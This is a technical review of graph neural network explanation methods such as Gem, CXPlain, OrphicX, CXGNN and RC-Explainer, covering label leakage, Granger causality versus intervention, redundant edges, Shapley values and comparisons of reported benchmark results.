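To detect such codes, they train a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on inputs where each feature is hidden at random with probability one half. The hiding doesn't depend on the input, so EVAL-X cannot learn a code. It was right 11.4% of the time when given the single pixels L2X selected, about as often as guessing among ten digits. Retraining an ordinary classifier on the selected pixels would not reveal the problem, because the new classifier could learn the code too.

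Their own method, REAL-X, trains its predictor on random selections in the same way. On the digits, its accuracy was 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% with EVAL-X. Two radiologists also ranked four methods' explanations of 50 chest X-rays by whether each explanation gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, while the other three methods, which train both networks together, averaged from 2.29 to 3.57.

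Gem and CXPlain don't have this particular problem. They calculate their targets before training the explainer and keep the original model's weights frozen, so no second network can learn to read the class from the mask. Signaling the class through the mask doesn't lower the explainer's loss unless the mask also matches the scores from removal. Jethani and colleagues therefore put CXPlain in a different group, which they criticize because the original model has to classify masked inputs unlike those it was trained on.

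Scoring features by removal also avoids a related problem, in which a selector omits a feature that matters only because it determines which other features to use. In one of the artificial datasets, the sign of one number determines which of two formulas generates the label. A selector can leave that number out because the predictor can infer which formula applies from the other features it selects. Across three such datasets, L2X selected this number in 24% to 62% of cases, while REAL-X always did. Removing the number from a frozen model's input would usually change the output, so it would get a high score.

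The true label can still leak into Gem's training targets in another way. Suppose a molecule has one group that pushes the target network towards "mutagenic" and another that pushes it towards "non-mutagenic". Distillation tends to keep the first group if the true label is "mutagenic" and the second if it is "non-mutagenic". The choice of subgraph then reveals the label even when the network gives the two classes similar probabilities for the whole molecule. To reproduce such targets without the label, the explainer has to predict the class from the graph, so some of its measured accuracy may come from predicting the class rather than from identifying what the target network relied on. Using the target network's predicted class to calculate the loss increases would remove the true label from the targets.

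A more general objection, from *GNNAnatomy* (2024), is that explaining a network with another black-box model merely moves the problem of trust from the first model to the second. This is a fair criticism of accepting any single prediction from Gem without checking it against the target network.

### Learning from imperfect targets

An explainer doesn't need perfect training targets. Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, studied what happens when a network learns from cheap estimates instead of exact scores. If $a$ is the network's prediction, $a^*$ the exact score and $\tilde{a}$ an estimate that is correct on average, then

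$$\mathbb{E}\,\|a - \tilde{a}\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|a - a^*\|^2 + N$$

where $N$ is the variance of the estimates. Training can't change $N$, so reducing the error on the noisy targets also reduces the error on the exact scores. For example, if the exact score is 0.4 and the estimates are 0.3 half the time and 0.5 the other half, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is 0.4. Noise makes training slower, but a systematic error makes the network learn the wrong scores, however much data it has.

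The trained network can therefore be more accurate than its own targets. In one experiment, a network learned to estimate how much each training image contributes to a classifier's performance on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The training targets, estimated from five random samples per image, correlated at 0.58 with the accurate values, while the network's predictions correlated at 0.81. In another experiment, networks learned Shapley values for 196 patches of each image from estimates based on 512 samples. Their predictions were about as accurate as estimates based on 10,000 to 40,000 samples. When Covert and colleagues used an estimator with a systematic error, the results were poor, as the theory predicts.

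The benefit also depends on the amount of training data. On two tabular datasets, it was small with 250 points and grew as the number approached 10,000.

These results support Gem less than they might seem to. A target network gives the same output each time it processes the same graph, so the loss increase from removing one edge has no random noise to average out. Most of the faults in Gem's targets are systematic, such as when the connectivity rule discards relevant edges. If the user wants scores that average over many combinations of edges, as Shapley values do, the loss increase from removing an edge from the intact graph is also a biased estimate of those scores.

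Random sampling could still make training more efficient for an explainer that predicts plain loss increases rather than distilled weights. Instead of removing all 31 bonds from each molecule, one at a time, one could remove five random bonds from each of about six times as many molecules and train only on those scores. This would take about the same number of removals, but the explainer would learn from a wider range of molecules. Covert and colleagues leave open how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between more examples and more accurate targets.

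They also found that training is harder when the scale of the scores varies greatly between inputs, as it does with LIME. Raw loss increases also vary greatly in scale, because of saturation.

### Adversarial explainers trained on removal scores

Two later explainers also learn from removals, as Gem does, but add a second network that scores the explanations. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a generator produces examples and a discriminator classifies them as real or generated, and the two are trained against each other. *GANExplainer* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses Gem's distilled subgraphs as training targets. Its generator assigns a weight to every edge. The generator's loss combines the discriminator's output with the squared difference between the target network's outputs on the whole graph and on the explanation.

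With $K = 7$ on Tree-Cycles, GANExplainer reached an explanation accuracy of 100%, against 74.3% for Gem, which is the source of its advertised 35% gain. On BA-Shapes with five edges, however, it scored 76.5% and Gem 94.1%, although the paper describes GANExplainer as the most accurate in all cases on the artificial datasets. GANExplainer also trailed Gem slightly on Mutagenicity with 25 and 30 edges and on NCI1 with 25. Li, Zhou and colleagues concede in a later journal article, *Reliable and Faithful Generative Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2024), that the method underperforms on real-world datasets.

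ACGAN-GNNExplainer is their attempt to fix this. It replaces distillation with a simpler procedure, which masks one edge at a time and uses the change in the predicted probability as the edge's weight. The generator also receives the class that the target network predicted, which Gem's explainer never gets. The discriminator has to identify the class of each explanation as well as judge whether it is real. The accuracies on molecules, with a fixed share of the edges kept, were:

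| Dataset | Edges kept | GNNExplainer | Gem | OrphicX | ACGAN-GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 50% | 61.8 | 57.4 | 45.4 | 61.8 |
| Mutagenicity | 70% | 63.1 | 65.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 |
| Mutagenicity | 90% | 78.1 | 79.0 | 81.1 | 79.0 |
| NCI1 | 50% | 59.6 | 56.5 | 56.2 | 65.7 |
| NCI1 | 70% | 67.9 | 68.4 | 60.8 | 68.6 |
| NCI1 | 90% | 81.3 | 83.2 | 81.0 | 84.5 |

ACGAN-GNNExplainer has the best score, or ties for it, in five of the six rows, but it beats Gem by only one molecule on NCI1 with 70% of the edges. On BA-Shapes with five edges, it scores 79.4%, compared with 94.1% for Gem.

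The reruns also help check Gem's original results. On BA-Shapes, Gem scored between 94% and 97% in both papers, close to the original figures. On Tree-Cycles with eight edges, it scored 77.1% in one and 71.4% in the other, well below the original 92.5%. On molecules, Gem again trailed GNNExplainer when the explanation was small, which makes that weakness more credible, although the same team ran both reruns as baselines for its own methods.

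Li and colleagues also measured deletion fidelity, the drop in accuracy when an explanation's edges are deleted. This is closer to what removal scores are meant to measure. On BA-Shapes, deleting Gem's top five edges lowered the target network's accuracy by 56 percentage points, while deleting GNNExplainer's lowered it by 71. GNNExplainer also did better on Mutagenicity at every size, but Gem did better on NCI1 at four of the five sizes. Training on the effects of single removals therefore doesn't guarantee finding the edges whose joint removal lowers accuracy the most.

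The adversarial methods depend more on the target network than Gem does. Their loss includes the target network's output for the explanation, so training the generator requires gradients through that network. ACGAN-GNNExplainer also brings back some of the conditions for leakage, because its generator receives the predicted class and its discriminator is trained to predict the class from the explanation. The reported accuracy is measured with the frozen target network, so encoding the class in a way that only the discriminator can detect would not raise it. But the generator could still learn to choose edges that help the discriminator identify the class in place of edges that the target network relied on.

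## In what sense the edge scores are causal

Schwab and Karlen describe CXPlain's scores as causal, and Lin and colleagues say the same of Gem's. Both papers take their definition of causality from the economist Clive Granger, who developed it for forecasting.

### Granger's definition

Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, wanted a definition that economists could test on time series, such as monthly prices. Let $U$ be all the information in the universe up to the present, and let $U - Y$ be the same information without the series $Y$. Let $\sigma^2(X \mid B)$ be the variance of the errors in the best possible forecast of $X$ from the information $B$. Then $Y$ causes $X$ if

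$$\sigma^2(X \mid U) < \sigma^2(X \mid U - Y)$$

In other words, $Y$ causes $X$ if knowing $Y$ makes forecasts of $X$ more accurate.

The definition assumes that causes come before their effects and that the available information includes everything relevant. Granger admitted that using all the information in the universe was "completely unreal". A practical test uses a chosen set of time series, and it can find spurious causes if the set leaves out something important. For example, a barometer improves storm forecasts if the forecaster has no other record of air pressure, but it adds nothing once air pressure is included.

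Granger returned to the subject in *Testing for Causality* (1980, reprinted 2010). The version of the definition quoted in *A review of the Granger-causality fallacy* (Maziarz, 2015) compares probabilities instead of error variances but keeps the two assumptions. Specialists usually treat the result with caution. *Causal Reasoning in Graphical Time Series Models* (Eichler, 2012) calls a series that passes Granger's test only "potentially" causal, because association is not causation.

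### The argument for a frozen network

The argument in the CXPlain paper has five steps.

1. A feature causes an output if the output is easier to predict with the feature than without it.
2. This test works if the available variables include everything relevant and the feature comes before the output.
3. On deterministic hardware and software, a trained model's output depends only on its input.
4. The model needs the input before it can compute the output.
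5. The loss increase from removing a feature therefore measures how much that feature caused the model's predictions to improve.

Lin and colleagues adapt this to graphs by replacing step 3 with the claim that the computation graph contains all the information that causes the prediction. Steps 3 and 4 are true, apart from the slight inexactness at the border of a GCN's computation graph. This is an advantage over economics, where nobody can verify the two assumptions from observations alone. But step 5 doesn't follow from Granger's definition, for three reasons.

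The first four steps are about the network's output, but the loss measures how well that output predicts the true label. For the definition to apply to the label, the graph would have to include everything relevant to the label, and the edges would have to come before it. For example, a list of a molecule's bonds leaves out its three-dimensional shape. In a citation network, authors usually choose a paper's subject before its references, so the edges come after the label.

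Granger also compares two different predictors, the best one that uses $Y$ and the best one that doesn't. Hendry (2017) writes in *Granger Causality* that, in practice, economists check whether dropping some variables worsens the fit of models of the remaining ones. CXPlain and Gem instead run a single frozen model twice. Because of this difference, a loss increase can be negative, like the −0.054 of edge c in the earlier example, but Granger's measure can't. The best possible predictor can ignore useless information, so extra information never makes it worse.

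Finally, Granger wrote that the theory is "not relevant for nonstochastic variables", meaning variables with no randomness. Suppose $X$ takes the values 2, 4, 6 and so on, while $Y$ takes the values 6, 9, 12 and so on. After two steps, adding 2 to $X$'s last value, 4, predicts its next value exactly, and so does taking two thirds of $Y$'s last value, 9. Neither forecast has any error, so the definition doesn't determine whether $Y$ causes $X$. A frozen network is also deterministic, and step 3 relies on this.

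Citing Granger therefore does little to justify calling the scores causal. A better reason is that deleting an edge and rerunning the network is an experiment.

### The network, the world and the subgraph

Calling an edge score causal could mean that the edge affects this network's output, that it affects the label in the world, or that the highest-scoring edges together cause the prediction. Removing one edge at a time supports only the first claim.

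If deleting a bond lowers a network's probability of "mutagenic" from 0.90 to 0.60, the deletion caused the change, because the weights and the rest of the input graph were the same in both runs. Medical researchers can't get evidence this direct because they can't observe the same patient with and without a treatment at the same moment. Lin and colleagues call the loss increase an "individual causal effect" (ICE), a reasonable name for the result of such a comparison. But the 2015 paper they cite for the term, by Goldstein and colleagues, uses ICE to mean "individual conditional expectation", a plot of how a model's prediction changes as one input varies.

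The same deletion is no evidence that the bond makes the substance mutagenic, because the network may be relying on a feature that only accompanies the real cause in much of the dataset. To test whether the bond matters, a chemist would have to make a similar substance without it and run the Ames test on that substance. Schwab and Karlen write that CXPlain's associations "do not in any way indicate that there is a causal relationship" between the model's inputs and outputs in the real world. When the highlighted bonds match what chemists already know, this suggests that the network has learned something sensible, but the evidence about mutagenicity still comes from the chemists.

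Lin and colleagues go further than Schwab and Karlen by treating a compact subgraph as "the main cause" of the prediction. They borrow the idea from neuroscience, where researchers have long believed that the connections around a brain area determine what it does. They require the target network to give the same probabilities for the subgraph as for the whole computation graph. This condition is perfect sufficiency, and it shows only that the network doesn't need the other edges to make the prediction.

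Granger also briefly considered groups of causes, for which he used a different test. A group of series causes $X$ if forecasts of $X$ get worse when the whole group is left out. The equivalent test for a subgraph deletes all its edges together and measures how much the prediction worsens, which is close to deletion fidelity. Testing whether the subgraph is sufficient on its own, or removing its edges one at a time, cannot replace this test.

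There may also be no single subgraph that counts as *the* cause. In the earlier example of a toxic molecule with two interchangeable bonds, either bond is enough for the prediction, so two explanations are equally justified. Philosophers and computer scientists have developed a theory for such cases, called actual causality, which defines when particular events count as causes of a particular outcome. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) bases its explanations on the theory's formal definitions of cause and explanation, although its algorithm computes only approximate explanations. Gem's paper includes no comparable definition for a subgraph.

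### The objection that Granger-based explainers aren't causal

*Graph Neural Network Causal Explanation via Neural Causal Models* (Behnam and Wang, 2024) argues that methods such as Gem are "causality-inspired" but do not give causal explanations. It objects that Granger causality shows only that one variable helps to predict another, not which is the cause and which is the effect. The objection about direction is a little unfair, since Granger used the order of events to determine it, but the point about prediction is correct. *Granger Causality in Extremes* (2024) also stresses, in its account of the definition, that Granger causality is about prediction and not about interventions.

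*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference between observing and intervening with a lawn sprinkler whose use depends on the season. Suppose it rains on 80% of days in the wet half of the year and 10% in the dry half, while the sprinkler runs on 10% of wet-season days and 90% of dry-season days. Only 17% of the days when the sprinkler runs are rainy, because most of them are in the dry season. If someone ran it every day, 45% of those days would be rainy. The observed 17% is $p(\text{rain} \mid \text{on})$, and the 45% under the intervention is $p(\text{rain} \mid do(\text{on}))$. The intervention breaks the link between the season and the sprinkler, so the sprinkler no longer carries information about the weather.

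Removing an edge is an intervention in this sense. In a dataset of molecules, a nitro group may often appear alongside a carbon ring, so comparing molecules with and without the group would mix up the effects of the two. Gem instead deletes one bond from a single molecule and leaves the ring in place, so whatever usually makes the two appear together doesn't affect the comparison. Behnam and Wang define interventions as changes made to a system to study the effect of a particular variable on an outcome, and Gem's deletions fit that definition if the system is the target network. Their objection therefore applies more to the Granger label than to the scores. The size of the effect still depends on what "removing" an edge changes, since a deletion can also alter the weights on other edges.

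This reply is weaker for the trained explainer, because its scores for a new graph are predictions of how much the loss would increase if each edge were deleted. Getting an experimental result requires deleting the edge and measuring the change in loss.

### CXGNN's causal model

Behnam and Wang's alternative, CXGNN, uses a structural causal model. Such a model consists of observed variables $V$, hidden variables $U$, a probability distribution $P(U)$, and a function for each observed variable that computes its value from its direct causes and the hidden variables. Simulating an intervention means replacing a variable's function with a fixed value and recalculating every variable that depends on it.

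For a chosen reference node, CXGNN's observed variables are the labels of that node and of its neighbours within $k$ hops. Each node and connecting edge also has a hidden variable that represents its effect on the reference node. Writing out all the combinations would be impractical for large graphs, so Behnam and Wang replace the functions with small neural networks, which makes the structure a neural causal model. They train these networks to minimise a cross-entropy loss between the reference node's label and the model's probability for it.

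CXGNN trains such a model around every node in the graph. It then calculates each node's "expressivity",

$$\text{exp}_v = \sum_{y_v} y_v\, p(y_v)$$

which, for labels of 0 and 1, is the modelled probability that the label is 1. The explanation is the neighbourhood of the node with the highest expressivity.

An example in the appendix with four nodes, A to D, illustrates how the method should work. The probability that A is 1 is 0.5 when one observes that C is 1, and is given as 0.58 when one sets C to 1. The second calculation adds a probability conditional on C being 1 to another conditional on C being 0. Such a sum can exceed 1, so 0.58 isn't a valid estimate of the intervention's effect.

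### Does CXGNN describe the network or the data?

To test whether an explainer describes the target network or the data, one can change the network and keep the data fixed. Behnam and Wang imagine a dataset in which the house motif often appears on a tree, and a network that learns to recognise the tree because it is easier to learn. A second network might learn the house instead. Deleting edges of the house would affect the second network's predictions much more than the first's, so the loss increases that Gem computes would differ. CXGNN would return the same subgraph for both networks, because its printed training algorithm never runs the target network and takes only the graph structure and a node label as inputs.

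CXGNN's model therefore describes the labelled data. Behnam and Wang write that the method can start from either the graph's true label or the network's predicted label, but the predicted label would carry very little information about how the network reached it. In their example, both networks can predict the right label for different reasons. An explainer that highlights the tree for the first network would be correct about that network, even though the tree is irrelevant to the true label.

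It is also doubtful that the method establishes causes in the data. Behnam and Wang acknowledge that nobody can recover causal properties from observed graphs and labels alone, so the results depend on the causal structure they assume. In the synthetic datasets, a node is labeled 1 if it belongs to the planted motif and 0 otherwise, so the labels identify the nodes that CXGNN is supposed to find.

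The main results are the percentages of 500 test graphs in which an explanation contained exactly the motif. RCExplainer, in the table below, is another causality-inspired method.

| Dataset | CXGNN | OrphicX | RCExplainer | Gem | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random graph + house | 100.0 | 39.0 | 100.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Random graph + grid | 44.0 | 43.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 2.2 |
| Random graph + cycle | 67.6 | 5.0 | 49.6 | 6.0 | 2.2 |
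| Tree + house | 99.4 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Tree + cycle | 61.2 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Tree + grid | 46.0 | 33.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Gem's low scores mostly reflect the size of its explanations. On the random graphs with houses, its explanations included 98% of the motif's nodes, but only 39% of the nodes it returned were in the motif. Since a house has five nodes, the explanations must have had about 12 nodes, as many as the average graph. An explanation that contains nearly the whole graph can't match the motif exactly, however well the explainer ranks the edges. On both cycle datasets, Gem found more of the motif's nodes than CXGNN did.

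Some of CXGNN's figures are inconsistent. On trees with houses, 99.4% of its explanations supposedly matched the motif exactly, but motif nodes made up only 61.7% of its explanations on average. An exact match contains only motif nodes, so the average should have been at least 99.4%.

The same problem affects the results on molecules. About 30% of CXGNN's explanations matched the correct subgraph exactly, so Behnam and Wang introduced a looser criterion, which accepts any part of that subgraph that is at least 60% of its size. This raised the scores to 67% for benzene rings and 75% for molecules with fluoride and carbonyl groups. Explanations that meet this criterion contain only correct atoms, yet the reported average shares of correct atoms were 21% and 16%. The results table lists the looser scores next to scores of 0 to 5.5% for the other methods, and it is unclear whether those methods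 were also scored with the looser criterion.

### Causal factors instead of edges

*Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues, 2020) uses "generative causal explanation" in a different sense from Gem. Gem is generative because its explainer generates an edge mask. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues train a model that generates new inputs, and explain a classifier by showing which changes to those inputs alter the classifier's output.

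Their generator $g$ turns a short list of numbers, called latent factors, into an input such as an image. The factors fall into two groups, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Changing the factors in $\alpha$ should change the classifier's output $Y$, while changing those in $\beta$ should change the input without affecting $Y$. For handwritten digits, $\alpha$ might control whether the digit looks like a 3 or an 8, and $\beta$ its slant and thickness.

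To measure the effect of $\alpha$, they use information flow. One sets $\alpha$ to each of its possible values, records the resulting class probabilities, and calculates how far they are, on average, from their overall mean:

$$I(\alpha \to Y) = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\left[\text{KL}\left(p(Y \mid do(\alpha)),\ \mathbb{E}_{\alpha'}\,p(Y \mid do(\alpha'))\right)\right]$$

Suppose a factor has two equally likely settings, and the classifier gives "3" a probability of 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other. The mean probability is 0.5, and the information flow is 0.368. The information flow would be zero if the probabilities were the same under both settings.

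In their model, nothing influences $\alpha$, and it is independent of $\beta$. Setting $\alpha$ to a value therefore has the same effect on the output as observing that value, and the information flow equals the ordinary mutual information $I(\alpha; Y)$. The full objective is

$$\max_g\ I(\alpha; Y) + \lambda\, \mathcal{D}\left(p(g(\alpha, \beta)),\ p(X)\right)$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ measures how closely the generated inputs resemble the real data. This second term addresses a weakness of removal, because the changed inputs should still look like ones the classifier might have encountered. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues caution that the causal interpretation depends on their modelling decisions, since mutual information normally measures only correlation.

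The explanation of a classifier of 3s and 8s used one factor in $\alpha$ and seven in $\beta$. Changing the factor in $\alpha$ turned one digit into the other and changed the classifier's output, while changing the factors in $\beta$ altered features such as thickness and slant. The explanation of a classifier of T-shirts, dresses and coats used two factors in $\alpha$ and four in $\beta$. Replacing a factor in $\alpha$ with a random value lowered the classifier's accuracy significantly, but replacing one in $\beta$ had a negligible effect.

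O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also insist that an explanation should use the classifier's output, not the true classes, because its purpose is to describe the classifier. CXPlain and Gem instead calculate the loss against the true label.

### OrphicX

*OrphicX* (Lin and colleagues) adapts the approach to graphs. An encoder gives each node a vector of 16 latent numbers. Three of them form the causal part $Z_c$, and the rest form the "spurious" part $Z_s$. The two parts together should let a decoder reconstruct the graph's edges, while the causal part alone produces the edge mask.

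Graphs add a complication because the target network receives node features $X$ as well as edges. In a molecule, the types of atoms are related to how they bond, and they also affect the prediction directly. They are therefore a confounder, a common influence that can make $Z_c$ seem more or less important than it is. OrphicX corrects for this with the backdoor adjustment, a standard formula in causal inference:

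$$P(y \mid do(Z_c)) = \sum_X P(y \mid Z_c, X)\,P(X)$$

The adjustment uses $P(X)$, the distribution of atoms across the whole dataset. An ordinary conditional probability would use $P(X \mid Z_c)$ instead, which gives more weight to the atoms that usually accompany a given structure. If every node has the same features, the sum has only one term and the adjustment changes nothing.

To calculate the sum for this correction, OrphicX combines structures and node features from different graphs, so the target network may have to classify a graph with one molecule's bonds and another molecule's atoms. Many of these combinations would be chemically impossible. The method also needs a lot of computation, since the reported settings use 25,000 sampled graphs for each estimate of the information flow.

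With $G_c$ as the explanation and $A_c$ as its edge weights, the complete objective is

$$\min\ -I(Z_c \to y) + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{VGAE}} + \lambda_2 \frac{\|A_c\|_1}{\|A\|_1} + \lambda_3\,\text{KL}(f(G_c), f(G))$$

The first term rewards a large causal effect. The second keeps the reconstructed graphs realistic, the third keeps the explanation small, and the fourth keeps the target network's output on the explanation close to its output on the whole graph. Training doesn't require true labels, but it does require the target network's gradients, which Gem doesn't need.

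The experiments measured how often the explanation kept the target network's original prediction:

| Dataset | Edges kept | OrphicX | Gem | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 5 | 82.4 | 64.7 | 67.6 | 59.5 |
| BA-Shapes | 9 | 100 | 91.2 | 85.3 | 64.3 |
| Tree-Cycles | 6 | 85.7 | 74.3 | 20.0 | 76.2 |
| Mutagenicity | 50% | 71.4 | 66.4 | 65.0 | 59.3 |
| Mutagenicity | 90% | 83.2 | 81.8 | 78.3 | 74.7 |
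| NCI1 | 50% | 66.9 | 61.8 | 64.2 | 57.7 |
| NCI1 | 90% | 85.4 | 83.9 | 81.8 | 71.0 |

OrphicX's advantage over Gem is uncertain. OrphicX had the highest score, or tied with Gem for it, in all 20 combinations of dataset and size. But Gem's score of 64.7% on BA-Shapes with five edges is far below the 93.4% in Gem's own paper and the 94.1% in Li and colleagues' reruns, either of which would have beaten OrphicX. In the reruns on molecules, OrphicX did better than Gem in only one of six comparisons.

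OrphicX's lead is clearer when the measure is agreement with the planted motifs. It had an AUC of 0.988 on both BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles, while Gem had 0.597 and 0.761, worse than using attention weights (0.815 and 0.824). Lin and colleagues suspect that Gem's distillation breaks up the motifs. On Mutagenicity, where an expert marked carbon rings with certain nitrogen groups as the correct answer, all four explainers scored at least 0.988.

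A further experiment added strong random noise to the causal factors, $Z_c$, which lowered the target network's accuracy on Mutagenicity from 93.5% to 82.6%. Adding the same noise to $Z_s$ lowered it only to 92.6%. This is good evidence that the network's predictions depend more on the factors in $Z_c$ than on those in $Z_s$. It is weaker evidence about individual edges, because the experiment changes latent numbers that influence many edges at once. A high weight on an edge in OrphicX's mask is not an estimate of how much the prediction would change if someone deleted that edge.

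## Edges that duplicate or depend on one another

Loss increases can be misleading when edges can replace one another or work only together. In each of two example molecules, the target network gives the true class a probability of 0.95 if bonds a and b are both present and 0.10 if both are missing, so removing both raises the loss by $\ln(0.95/0.10)$, or 2.25.

In the first molecule, either bond alone is enough to keep the probability at 0.95, so each bond scores 0, the same as a bond that the network ignores. In the second molecule, the network needs both bonds, and the probability falls to 0.10 if either is missing. Each bond scores 2.25, and their sum of 4.50 counts the same effect twice.

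Double counting does little harm if the explanation keeps the $K$ highest-scoring edges, because both bonds belong in it. Redundancy is worse, because the explanation may leave out both bonds even though the prediction depends on having one of them.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the contributions of edges "are not independent". Their example is a cycle, in which one node can be both a direct neighbour of another and two hops away from it, so its information arrives by two routes. The theory in their appendix nevertheless assumes that edges are selected independently. In practice, they rely on distillation to handle the dependence.

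### Distillation and the order of deletion

Distillation undoes any deletion that raises the loss, so it deletes whichever of the two redundant bonds comes first, say a, and keeps the other with a weight of 2.25. Both bonds score 0, so which one it deletes can depend on their order in the data file.

This repairs the worst fault of the single removals, since one bond now stays in the explanation with a weight equal to the pair's combined contribution. But a could take b's place, so deleting only b from the original molecule would not change the prediction. A reader who sees a high weight on b and none on a will probably conclude, wrongly, that b is crucial and a is irrelevant. A chemist who made that mistake might redesign the molecule without b, hoping to make it harmless, and get the same prediction as before.

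The repair also depends on the bonds being perfectly redundant. Suppose that losing either bond alone lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.94. The loss then rises by 0.011, and the algorithm undoes the deletion because it accepts no increase. Both bonds stay, each with a weight of only 0.011. The last step keeps the $K$ edges with the largest weights without running the target network again, so it can discard both bonds. A threshold would prevent this. If the algorithm accepted any deletion that raised the loss by less than 0.05, for example, it would delete a and give b a weight of 2.24.

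### Shapley values

A Shapley value doesn't depend on any one order. Imagine removing all the edges and putting them back one at a time in a random order. An edge's Shapley value is the average fall in the loss when that edge returns, taken over all possible orders. For $n$ edges, the formula is

$$\phi_e = \sum_{S \subseteq E \setminus \{e\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S \cup \{e\}) - v(S)\right]$$

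where $E$ is the set of edges and $v(S)$ is how far the loss falls when the edges in $S$ return. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the edges in $S$ come before $e$.

Two bonds can be restored in only two orders. If the bonds are redundant, restoring bond a lowers the loss by 2.25 when it comes first and by 0 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.13. If the network needs both bonds, the two reductions are swapped and the average is the same. The table also includes a pair with independent effects, where the probability is 0.31 with either bond alone.

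| Bonds | Loss increase from removing one | Fall in loss from restoring one when both are missing | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0 | 2.25 | 1.13 | −2.25 |
| Needed together | 2.25 | 0 | 1.13 | 2.25 |
| Independent | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0 |

The Shapley values of a and b always add up to 2.25, the effect of removing both. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* that this property, called efficiency, is one of four axioms that together uniquely define the Shapley value. The other three are symmetry (interchangeable edges get equal values), the dummy axiom (an edge that never changes the output gets zero) and linearity (an edge's value for the sum of two output measures is the sum of its values for each).

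But the Shapley value is 1.13 in every row, so it doesn't tell a reader whether the bonds duplicate each other, depend on each other or do neither. Xian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *GISExplainer*, make this objection and propose measuring the interaction as well. They treat the pair as a single player, calculate its Shapley value, and subtract the value that each bond has when the other is absent:

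$$B(a,b) = \phi_{\{a,b\}} - \left(\phi_{a\,\mid\,b\text{ absent}} + \phi_{b\,\mid\,a\text{ absent}}\right)$$

This is $2.25 - (2.25 + 2.25) = -2.25$ for the redundant bonds and $2.25 - (0 + 0) = 2.25$ for the bonds that the network needs together.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. An exact calculation needs the target network's output for every subset of edges, which is impractical even for a molecule with 31 bonds. Sampling 100 random orders would take about 3,000 runs, compared with 32 for the single removals. A faster check is to remove each pair of bonds in turn, which takes 465 extra runs. This would detect two interchangeable bonds but miss a set of three, because removing any two leaves one that is enough.

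### Causal screening and RC-Explainer

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforced Causal Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, build the explanation by adding edges instead of removing them. Their procedure, causal screening, starts with no edges. At each step, it tries every remaining edge and adds the one with the highest score,

$$A(e \mid S) = p(\hat{y} \mid G)\,\ln\frac{p(\hat{y} \mid S \cup \{e\})}{p(\hat{y} \mid S)}$$

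where $S$ is the set of edges chosen so far and $\hat{y}$ is the class that the target network predicts on the whole graph. The logarithm is the fall in the loss, measured against the predicted class, when $e$ joins the chosen edges. The factor in front is the same for every edge in the graph and doesn't affect the ranking.

In one mutagenic molecule, the target network gave "mutagenic" a probability of 0.72 when it received only one nitrogen–oxygen bond and 0.95 with two. A nitrogen–carbon bond alone gave 0.31, and adding a carbon–carbon bond raised this only to 0.35. Causal screening therefore favours the second nitrogen–oxygen bond once it has chosen the first.

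For the redundant bonds in the earlier example, the first bond the search tries scores 2.14 (0.95 times 2.25), and the other then scores 0. Like distillation, the search keeps one bond and does not show that the other could replace it. When the network needs both bonds together, neither raises the probability at the first step, so the search cannot distinguish them from irrelevant bonds. If it happens to add a, then b scores 2.14 at the next step. Adding edges one at a time therefore has difficulty finding these pairs, which single removals detect easily.

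Trying every edge at every step is also slow. It takes 360 runs of the target network to choose 15 of 31 bonds, and about 34,000 to choose 60 of the 595 edges in a typical graph from REDDIT-MULTI-5K, a set of online discussion networks.

Wang and colleagues therefore train a network, RC-Explainer, to pick the edges without trying them all. A graph neural network computes a vector for each node, and a small perceptron combines the vectors of an edge's two end nodes into a vector for that edge. A second perceptron, with separate output weights for each predicted class, scores the edge from its vector and a summary of the edges already chosen. A softmax over the remaining edges turns the scores into probabilities for the next pick.

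Training uses reinforcement learning, in which a network becomes more likely to repeat choices that earned high rewards. The reward for adding an edge is its score $A(e \mid S)$, plus 1 if the target network now predicts the original class from the chosen edges, or minus 1 if it doesn't. As printed, the training formula credits each pick only with its own reward. If the target network needs two bonds together, the first one picked therefore earns −1, the same as an irrelevant bond, while the second earns 3.14. The second bond's reward can still make the first pick somewhat more likely, because RC-Explainer uses the same weights at every step and gives similar bonds similar scores.

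Wang and colleagues compared the explainers by the percentage of graphs that kept their predicted class when the target network received only the top 10% of edges. The third dataset, Visual Genome, consists of photographs described as graphs of objects and their relations.

| Dataset | RC-Explainer | CXPlain | PGExplainer | Time per graph, RC-Explainer | Time per graph, CXPlain | Time per graph, PGExplainer |
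|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 98.6 | 86.8 | 67.4 | 0.68 s | 1.74 s | 0.03 s |
| REDDIT-MULTI-5K | 47.2 | 27.9 | 17.5 | 23.8 s | 13.4 s | 0.02 s |
| Visual Genome | 97.6 | 57.8 | 58.0 | 0.34 s | 1.77 s | 0.03 s |

CXPlain is the most relevant comparison because it learns from single removals. RC-Explainer leads it by 12 to 40 percentage points, or by 8 to 13 points when averaged over explanations of every size. (The paper's text gives RC-Explainer's average on REDDIT-MULTI-5K as 0.901, which is the figure for Visual Genome, but its table gives 0.521.) Part of the lead probably comes from accounting for earlier picks. Another part may come from the reward, which includes a point for keeping the predicted class, and the test measures the same thing.

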